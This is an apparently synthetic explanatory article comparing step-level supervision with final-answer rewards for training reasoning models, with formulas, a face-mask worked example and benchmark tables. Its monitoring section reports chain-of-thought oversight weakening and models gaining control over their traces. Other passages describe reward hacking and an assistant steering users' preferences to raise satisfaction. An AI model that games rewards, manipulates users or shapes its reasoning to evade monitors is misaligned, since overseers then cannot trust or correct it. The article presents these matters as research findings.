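# Training Reasoning Models on Verified Reasoning Traces or on Final-Answer Rewards

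## What can a model's reasoning be trained on?

A language model is a program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The finished model produces answers the same way, adding one token at a time to the text so far.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. These written steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Writing them can make the final answer much more likely to be correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a fairly small model on school word problems. It solved 20.6% of such problems when it wrote a full solution first, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to give only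 the answer. Models have since improved greatly. By July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI were solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Pre-training makes a model fluent, and further training teaches it to reason well, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model an input and the output they want, then adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that output more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and developers score them and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next piece of text.

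### Three training signals

Training requires some way to separate good reasoning from bad. The simplest is trace imitation, which is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, including their steps. People can write these solutions, as they did for GSM8K, a dataset released by Cobbe and colleagues. It contains 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps, with solutions in ordinary language. The solutions can also come from a stronger model, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 such examples.

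In process supervision, people grade each step of solutions that the model itself has written. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released 800,000 of these labels as PRM800K. Nobody can read every solution a model writes during training, so researchers use such labels to train a second model, a process reward model (PRM), to score new steps.

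A final-answer reward, or outcome reward, ignores the reasoning steps. A program compares the last number or expression with an answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can compute is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of how such programs fail, credits the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A learned version, the outcome reward model (ORM), predicts whether a solution reaches the right final answer.

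In slightly simplified notation, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two kinds of reward as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

$$R_{\text{proc}}=r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_T$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the answer, $T$ the number of steps in the trace, and $r_t$ the score for step $t$ given the problem and everything before that step. A single number at the end of a long solution cannot locate a mistake. A sum over steps can, provided that somebody supplies the step scores and that they are right.

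### The face-mask problem

A school problem printed by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, shows how far these signals can disagree about the same piece of text. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer is 12. A model that the researchers had trained only on final answers produced a solution that runs, slightly condensed, as follows:

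1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so that is 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. He goes out 6 masks a day and "there are 2 days in a day", so that is 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
3. Final answer: 12.

Line 2 correctly multiplies by two, since the question asks about two days, but the reason stated there is false.

The final-answer reward is 1, exactly what a flawless solution would earn.

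Step labels instead grade each line of the solution. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Every step before the mistake counts as correct, and the mistake and every step after it count as incorrect. Line 1 therefore passes, while lines 2 and 3 fail. Line 3 fails even though it contains the right number, because the label records whether the reasoning so far is sound. With one point per correct line, the solution scores 1 out of 3.

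Whether trace imitation teaches a model to write sentences like line 2 depends on how the solutions were chosen. A careful person writing a solution would never include line 2. But a lot of training text comes from models, and developers commonly clean it with an answer filter, sampling many solutions and training only on those with the right final answer. The face-mask solution passes this filter, and imitating it makes sentences like line 2 slightly more likely. The model behind the example learned this way. Its "final-answer" training was expert iteration, which consists of repeated rounds of sampling solutions, filtering them by answer and imitating those that remain. So imitating verified traces and rewarding final answers can be nearly the same when verification checks only the final answer.

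A stricter filter might check the arithmetic. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) describes a program that does this for GSM8K's own solutions by extracting each formula, evaluating it and comparing the result with the number in the text. Such a program would pass the face-mask solution, because its equations, 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, are correct and the mistake is in the English between them. Arithmetic errors were unlikely anyway, since Uesato and colleagues let their models use a calculator, which filled in the results.

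Final-answer rewards remain popular despite such cases because they need little human labelling. Uesato and colleagues put the amount at one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. They also call the face-mask solution "lemon-picked", meaning that they chose it for being bad, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### What is judged, and who judges it

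The meaning of "verified" reasoning depends on what is judged and who or what judges it, two questions that people often conflate. The verdict may cover the answer, a step, or a whole solution or proof. It may come from a person, a checker, or a grader. A checker is a program that decides correctness mechanically, such as an answer matcher or the proof assistant Lean, which tests proofs written in a formal language. A grader is a language model that judges written reasoning or proofs.

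| What is judged | Who judges | What "verified" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Answer-matching checker | The last expression matches the key |
| Arithmetic in the steps | Formula-evaluating checker | Every written equation holds |
| Each step | Person, or a PRM trained on people's labels | The judge found no mistake so far |
| Whole written proof | Person or grader | The judge accepts the argument |
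| Whole formal proof | Lean | The proof establishes the formal statement |

Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean can certify a proof of a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. The human solutions in GSM8K were checked less strictly. Cobbe and colleagues based their quality control on whether workers agreed about the answers, and estimated from this that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors.

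The choice of judge matters even when what is judged stays the same. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which both judges only decided whether a response was correct. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the incorrect ones. Human judges also make mistakes, and the survey cites an estimate that errors affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K.

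The same holds for judgments of reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of one model, one trained with a deterministic program scoring its reasoning and the other with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scoring it on the same four criteria. The version trained under the language-model judge often drifted into an informal, thinking-out-loud style, perhaps because the judge scored self-questioning as careful reasoning. Its training also took about 25% longer.

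Lightman and colleagues designed an experiment to study the two questions separately. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels: step grades from a large PRM, a single verdict per solution from that same PRM, or a check of the final answer. Comparing the PRM's step grades with its whole-solution verdicts isolates the value of locating the mistake. The final-answer check is a different grading method, which accepts solutions like the face-mask one.

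### The effects to compare

Answer accuracy is the share of test problems on which the final answer matches the key. It depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. One imitation-trained model in the study by Uesato and colleagues missed 41.1% of problems when it gave one answer to each, and 22.3% when the researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Two training methods can therefore be compared on accuracy only if both are tested with the same procedure.

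Trace error is the share of solutions with correct final answers that have at least one wrong step. Such a solution is called flawed-correct, and accuracy doesn't detect its errors. Uesato and colleagues excluded solutions with wrong answers because anyone with an answer key can discard those, and undetected errors are more worrying. Trace error is hard to measure. Two raters judging whether a correct-answer trace had no wrong steps agreed 87% of the time, but most traces were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 at perfect agreement, was only 0.34. For the model behind the face-mask example, estimated trace error ranged from 7.9% if both raters had to see the error to 31.7% if one was enough, so small differences in trace error are unreliable.

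Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow and check a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score legibility from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the question) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A second score, coverage, measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. Neither score is meant to reward correctness. The face-mask solution is unsound but fairly legible, because a reader can follow it well enough to see exactly where it goes wrong.

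Other researchers define legibility by what a reader can do with the trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give a weaker model the start of a trace and test whether it can finish the problem. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) hides the problem, cuts the trace off before its answer and asks a reader model to predict where the trace is heading. The choice of definition matters. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility in the study by Emmons and colleagues but came eleventh of twelve on Roytburg and colleagues' main test. The two studies used different problem sets, but a gap that wide suggests they measured different things. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) also stress, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, that a trace can be easy to check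 without having driven the model's answer, or can drive the answer and still be hard to check.

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Its clearest symptom is a reward that rises while correctness falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out the conditions under which this happens, and prove that what a developer sees during ordinary RLVR is in general not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts. Measuring hacking therefore requires a second, more trustworthy judgment of at least some outputs. Whether the face-mask solution counts as a reward error depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi treat such a case as a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but the reward worked if the number 12 was all the designer wanted.

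Generalization is performance on problems unlike those in training. Uesato and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on pre-algebra questions from a different collection. Lightman and colleagues tested on physics, calculus, chemistry and competition-mathematics exams released after they assembled their pre-training data, so the model could not have memorised them.

### Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning

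People often want only the right answer to a word problem. When a model acts on their behalf, its trace is also useful because someone can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) proposed watching traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, such as a plan to trick a user into handing over control of a computer. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

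In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that it is now common to have one language model review another's actions, its trace, or both. They also find that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening in the frontier models they test, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase a model's control over what appears in its trace, and expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

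The choice of training signal is partly a safety decision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that rewarding steps directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, whereas rewarding outcomes may reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues made a related point about tampering. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Rewarding each action on its merits would remove that incentive.

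The same paper gives two reasons for caution. First, a written trace does not necessarily represent the computation that produced the answer, so approving the steps may not amount to approving that computation. Second, the paper compares these signals in mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the result, so rewarding right answers also encourages right steps. Uesato and colleagues expected this effect to be weaker where bad behaviour can raise the score, as when manipulating users improves their satisfaction ratings.

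## How does each training signal change the model?

All of these methods change the model through the same basic operation. The training program goes through a solution token by token and adjusts the weights so that each token becomes more or less likely in its place. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the most widely used RLVR algorithm, fits the methods into one formula for the direction of that adjustment:

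$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} c_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $o$ is a written solution of $L$ tokens, $\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ given the problem and the preceding tokens, and $c_t$ is the credit for that token. Positive credit makes the token more likely, negative credit makes it less likely, and zero credit has no effect. The methods differ in where they get solutions and how they set the credit.

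| Method | Source of the solutions | Credit for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trace imitation | People or another model | 1 |
| Expert iteration | The policy, in rounds | 1 if the solution passes the filter, otherwise 0 |
| RLVR with a final-answer reward | The current policy | Positive or negative, equal across a solution |
| Reinforcement learning on step scores | The current policy | Varies from step to step |

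### Trace imitation

With credit fixed at 1, training maximises the log-likelihood of the given solutions $D$:

$$J_{\text{imitation}}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,o)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})$$

A token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 contributes about −0.01 to this sum and leaves almost no room for improvement, while a token at 0.05 contributes about −3. Training therefore mostly raises the probability of tokens the model would not have written by itself, which may belong to a clever substitution, a habit of numbering the steps, or a mistake. The objective does not distinguish between these. If the face-mask solution is in the training set, the objective treats "there are 2 days in a day" the same way as the multiplication beside it.

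A model trained too long to imitate solutions also starts to memorise them. Uesato and colleagues stopped training after 70 updates, slightly more than two passes through the GSM8K solutions, because the model's predictions of held-out solutions had begun to get worse.

Training on traces has a further weakness, even when every trace is perfect. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that the model continues other people's text during training but must then continue its own. After a mistake, it may be in a position that no training solution passed through.

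### Expert iteration

Training on the policy's own solutions reduces this mismatch. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave an early version for language models, which needs a large set of problems with answers but only a handful of worked solutions:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it attempt every problem.
2. Keep the solutions whose final answers match the key.
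3. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on what remains.
4. Attempt the problems again with the fine-tuned model, and repeat until accuracy levels off.

Step 3 starts from the original model each time to avoid overfitting. Zelikman and colleagues observe that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the filter gives failed solutions zero credit.

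STaR learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, so the loop stalls once the model has learned what it can from the problems it can solve. STaR addresses this with "rationalization", in which the model is given the correct answer as a hint and writes a solution leading to it. The hint is then deleted, so the model trains as if it had found the solution unaided. On addition with up to five digits, 16 rounds of STaR reached 89.5% accuracy, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without steps. However, rationalization risks training the model on unsound reasoning, because the filter does not check whether a solution written backwards from the answer actually justifies it. STaR remains a common baseline, but *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that its accuracy gains often come with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

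Uesato and colleagues also ran expert iteration with reward models instead of an answer key as the filter. In the ORM version, they sampled 96 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. In the PRM version, the model generated 96 candidates for the next step and the PRM selected one, repeating this until an answer appeared or the solution reached 15 steps. In both versions, they then trained the policy to imitate the selected solutions. For runs that started without fine-tuning on human solutions, they discarded samples from earlier rounds because those samples had many trace errors that they did not want the model to copy.

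The freshness of the samples also matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on filtered samples drawn once from the starting model with training on filtered samples drawn from the policy as it changed. The two methods performed about equally well early in training, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later.

### RLVR and the group-relative advantage

Expert iteration never makes a bad solution less likely, except indirectly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, uses failures too. It samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, scores them, and gives each one an advantage, which measures how it did relative to the group. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write it out as

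$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

If four samples earn final-answer rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the samples' advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a sample gets that sample's advantage as its credit.

If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO therefore has the same problem as STaR with questions the model never gets right. Drawing more samples per problem helps, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

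The final-answer reward gives every step in a sample the same credit, whether or not the step is correct. If the face-mask solution is one of the two right answers, its false sentence gets +1. If another sample has ten correct lines but then miscopies a digit and gets the wrong answer, those ten lines get −1. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this lack of step-level credit as its reason for adding step supervision to GRPO. Over many groups, these errors cancel out only to the extent that good steps appear more often in samples with right answers.

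The full objective has two brakes on how fast the policy moves:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a token in a good sample by more than 20% does not improve the objective further. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's predictions have moved from those of a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits policy changes in similar ways, but it also trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to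 predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

### What a reward model learns from

*DeepSeekMath* itself mostly used GRPO with a learned reward model, and RLVR as now practised puts a checker in that place. The two kinds of reward model, ORMs and PRMs, can share an architecture and a loss. With $s$ for the model's predicted probability and $\ell$ for the label, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, train both on cross-entropy, which in its usual form is

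$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}}=-\big[\ell\log s+(1-\ell)\log(1-s)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\ell_k\log s_k+(1-\ell_k)\log(1-s_k)\big]$$

The ORM has a single label $\ell$, which is 1 if the final answer is right, while the PRM has a separate label $\ell_k$ for each of the $K$ steps. What a PRM measures therefore depends on where its step labels come from.

Lightman and colleagues got their step labels from people. Labellers marked a step negative unless it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A step that met these conditions was positive if it made progress and neutral if it didn't. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them towards one route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. For most of the data, they stopped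 at the first negative step. To learn more from each label, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had wrong answers. This was efficient, but labellers therefore saw few solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, like the face-mask one.

### Labels by continuation

Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with a calculation. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step, had a model finish it eight times, and checked the eight final answers:

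$$v_k=\frac{\text{continuations from step }k\text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all continuations from step }k}$$

If six of the eight continuations are right, the step's soft label is 0.75. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation is right and 0 if none is. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard labels. They labelled the steps of roughly 440,000 solutions without human annotators.

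Most of the compute goes to generating continuations, and a 16-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 128 of them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with a binary search called OmegaPRM. The search starts at the solution's midpoint. If any continuation from there succeeds, the first error must come later, and if none does, it probably came earlier. Four such tests are enough for 16 steps, which takes 32 continuations. In general, the number of continuations grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and reuses them, and it produced more than 1.5 million labels.

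The trouble is that a continuation label measures something different from what a careful reader would. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, separate the two quantities:

$$\text{validity}=P(\text{steps }1,\ldots,k\text{ are correct}\mid x)$$

$$\text{value}=P(\text{the final answer will be right}\mid x,\ \text{steps }1,\ldots,k)$$

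Continuations estimate how likely the model is to reach the correct final answer from a given step. Line 2 of the face-mask solution ends with 12 masks every two days. Almost any continuation would copy the 12 into the final answer, so the line would score close to 1, although Uesato and colleagues' annotation rule marks it incorrect. The opposite error happens on hard problems, where a good first step scores 0 if the model finishing the solution is too weak to get anywhere from it. With a stronger model, the same step would get a different label. Luo and colleagues state that the binary search depends on such errors being absent.

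*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares PRMs trained on different labels. It tests them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that the solution is sound. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions. Continuation labels on 860,000 samples gave an average F1 of 40.1. A grader's labels on the same samples gave 46.5, and human labels on only 264,000 samples gave 56.5. The PRM trained on continuation labels did better than the one trained on human labels on GSM8K, 74.0 to 68.2, but worse on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, 19.8 to 44.3.

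When the same PRMs had to pick one of eight solutions and only the final answer counted, the order reversed. PRMs trained on continuation labels scored 65.9%, and those trained on human labels scored 64.9%. The gap is small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, but the direction makes sense because continuation labels reflect a forecast of the final answer. Zhang and colleagues' solution was to keep only the samples where the continuations and the grader located the first error in the same place. This kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the grader's labels for the full set.

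Continuation labels are still in use. In October 2026, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* applied them to writing software tests, and human reviewers accepted 404 of 450 step labels. But the labels remain "anchored to the final target", as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts it, even in domains where they agree well with human judgment.

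### Turning step scores into one score

To compare whole solutions, researchers have to combine the step scores. Suppose that a PRM scores three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9.

- The sum is 2.0. Ten steps at 0.2 each would have the same sum, so adding steps can make up for bad ones.
- The product is 0.162. Lightman and colleagues treat this as the probability that every step is correct. It slightly penalises length: ten steps at 0.9 come to only 0.35.
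- The minimum is 0.2. A solution is then as good as its worst step, however many steps it has.

For choosing among solutions with a PRM trained on human labels, the product of the step scores works about as well as the minimum. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

Taking the product or the minimum of the step scores doesn't make much sense with continuation labels, because the scores forecast whether the solution will end correctly. A low score on the second step followed by 90% on the third describes a solution that went wrong and then recovered. If the scores measured validity instead, the second step would probably be wrong and nothing in the third could repair it. Each forecast also accounts for all the earlier steps, so multiplying the forecasts counts the same evidence repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues argue for using only the last score in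 this case. In their tests, it beat the product and the minimum for PRMs trained on continuations, but did worse for PRMs trained on human or grader labels.

### Choosing solutions and training the policy

A reward model can be useful without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only in this way, so their results show how well a PRM recognises good solutions but don't directly show how training on its scores would affect a policy. Uesato and colleagues used a variant that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. For example, three solutions that answer 12 and score 0.4 each have a total of 1.2, so 12 would beat an answer of 18 from a single solution that scores 0.9.

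Training on the scores is more demanding because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including solutions it rates highly by mistake. The policy's new solutions also look less and less like those the reward model learned from. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a PRM is still a learned judge, so it brings back the risk of gaming that RLVR had removed by using a program. *DeepSeekMath* tried to keep the reward model up to date by retraining it on fresh samples mixed with 10% older data.

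Wang and colleagues combined the two uses. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with a reward at the end of each step, which raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Selecting among the trained model's samples with their PRM then raised accuracy to 43.5%. The second gain was much larger, but selection requires generating many samples for every question, while training happens only once.

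Training has to convert step scores into credit for individual tokens. The standard rule credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, and *DeepSeekMath* does this after normalising the scores across the group. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually select solutions by their lowest step score but train with the sum. It proposes using the minimum for both, so that in training every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get zero. Its PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, so the example's scores must be rescaled to run from −1 to 1, becoming 0.8, −0.6 and 0.8.

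| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled score | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Credit under the sum | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Credit under the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

These are the values before subtracting a baseline. With summed scores, the wrong second step still gets a positive value because a good step follows it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, summed scores were also easy to game, and training on them collapsed almost immediately.

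### Mixing step and answer rewards

Step scores and final-answer rewards can go into the same update. Slightly simplified, Cheng and colleagues set the credit for a token in step $k$ of sample $i$ to

$$c_{i,k}=\big(r_i-\bar r_{-i}\big)+\Big(\sum_{m\ge k}s^{*}_{i,m}-b\Big)$$

where $r_i$ is the final-answer reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other samples for that problem, $s^{*}$ are the step scores after a transformation that makes their sum behave like the minimum, and $b$ is a baseline. For four samples with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first bracket adds about 0.67 to every token of a right solution and subtracts 0.67 from every token of a wrong one. The second bracket then separates the steps within each solution. Their best model came from step rewards supplemented with just 10% verifiable rewards, and averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks. A small amount of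 hard evidence about answers apparently goes a long way towards keeping a learned judge honest.

Chen and colleagues instead combine the two signals when selecting solutions. Their reward model separately scores the validity of the steps so far and the chance of eventual success, then ranks solutions by a weighted sum of the two scores. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems they had not trained on, choosing from 512 samples this way got 50.4% right, compared with 47.3% for an ordinary PRM.

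### Learning from demonstrations without a checker

All the rewards so far need an answer key, step labels, or a model trained on one of them. Essays and poems usually have none of these, only examples of good work by experts. The examples seldom include the reasoning that led to them, which limits the obvious option of imitating them. In principle, one could maximise the probability of the expert's answer summed over every trace that might have produced it, but there are far too many traces to add up.

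Cai and colleagues get around this with two roles played by a single model. The policy writes a trace and an answer. A critic then sees the question with two answers, one from the policy and one from the expert, and says which is the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{critic}}=\mathbf{1}\{\text{picks the expert's}\}+\tau_{\text{critic}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{tie}\}$$

$$R_{\text{policy}}=\mathbf{1}\{\text{critic picks the policy's}\}+\tau_{\text{policy}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{tie}\}$$

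where each $\tau$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and GRPO trains both roles at once. The tie matters because a critic facing two equally good answers could otherwise only guess, and its guesses would be noise in the policy's reward. Removing that option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6% in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The critic reads the answers and never the trace, so this is still a reward on outcomes, with a learned judge where RLVR has a checker.

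On Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, the method reached 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for RLVR with a real checker and 40.7% for imitating the expert answers. On the harder problems of DeepMath, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5%, well above the best alternative without a checker (49.3%) but well below RLVR (66.2%). So where a checker exists, training with it still works better. Poetry has no such checker. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the trained model's poems better than the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after plain imitation, so those figures depend on one language model's judgments.

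## Does grading the steps lead to more correct answers?

Step grades cost more than answer checks, so much of the argument for them has depended on whether they also produce more correct answers. They clearly can produce more when a reward model is only used to choose among finished solutions. When the grades are used to train the policy itself, the gains are less consistent and depend heavily on how the grades enter the update. These gains also come almost entirely from small models.

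### A tie on answers in 2022

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison on problems written in ordinary language. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,100 GSM8K problems in two ways. One version imitated the dataset's human solutions. The other was given five worked examples and then trained by expert iteration, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. For each of 1,319 test problems, the researchers sampled 96 solutions and selected one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. Raters then checked for wrong steps in 200 solutions per model that had reached the correct answer. In the last column below, the lower figure counts a mistake only if both raters found it, and the higher figure counts it if either did.

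| Training | Selection | Answer error | Trace error | Range across raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Final-answer training | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Trace imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Trace imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Final-answer training | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Imitation, then expert iteration with an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
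| Imitation, then expert iteration with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training differ by only 16 correct answers, which is within the noise. They differ much more in trace error. The raters' ranges are wide and overlap, but the final-answer model has more trace error at both ends.

The tie on answers depends on the voting. When each model gave a single answer, always taking the most probable next token, the final-answer model missed 36.4% of the problems and the imitation model missed 41.1%. Voting over 96 samples helped the imitation model more and closed the gap.

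Neither of these two models learned from step grades, so the relevant comparison is between the two reward models, the PRM and the ORM. The PRM had almost no advantage, getting about nine more questions right than the ORM when both selected among answers from the same imitation-trained policy. When the reward models also guided the policy's training, the ORM version did slightly better.

This was a weak test of step grades. Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 annotated solutions for training the PRM, so they started with the ORM's weights and trained them further on the step labels. The ORM's predictions also tended to agree with those labels, so the PRM had less to add.

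Lower trace error did seem to help with answers when systems could decline some questions. Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline the questions on which the selected solution had the lowest reward-model score. Declining 30% cut the answer error of the imitation model with PRM selection about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, while the final-answer model's error fell only about threefold. The researchers suggest that a reward model's confidence estimates can be more accurate when wrong steps reliably indicate a wrong answer, but they didn't test this explanation.

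### Choosing among many solutions

A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step grades, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has step labels for 75,000 solutions, almost fifty times as many as Uesato and colleagues had annotated. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to write one step per line, sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and had a reward model pick one solution per problem. The PRM picked a solution with the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions sampled.

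No policy was trained on these scores, so the 78.2% measures how well a PRM selects from a large pool of solutions, and a user would have to generate that pool for every question. Lightman and colleagues rely on the same evidence when they claim that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers lose by choosing a safer method, so a negative tax means the safer method also performs better.

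The PRM's advantage carried over to the recent science and mathematics exams. With 100 solutions per question to choose from, the results were:

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

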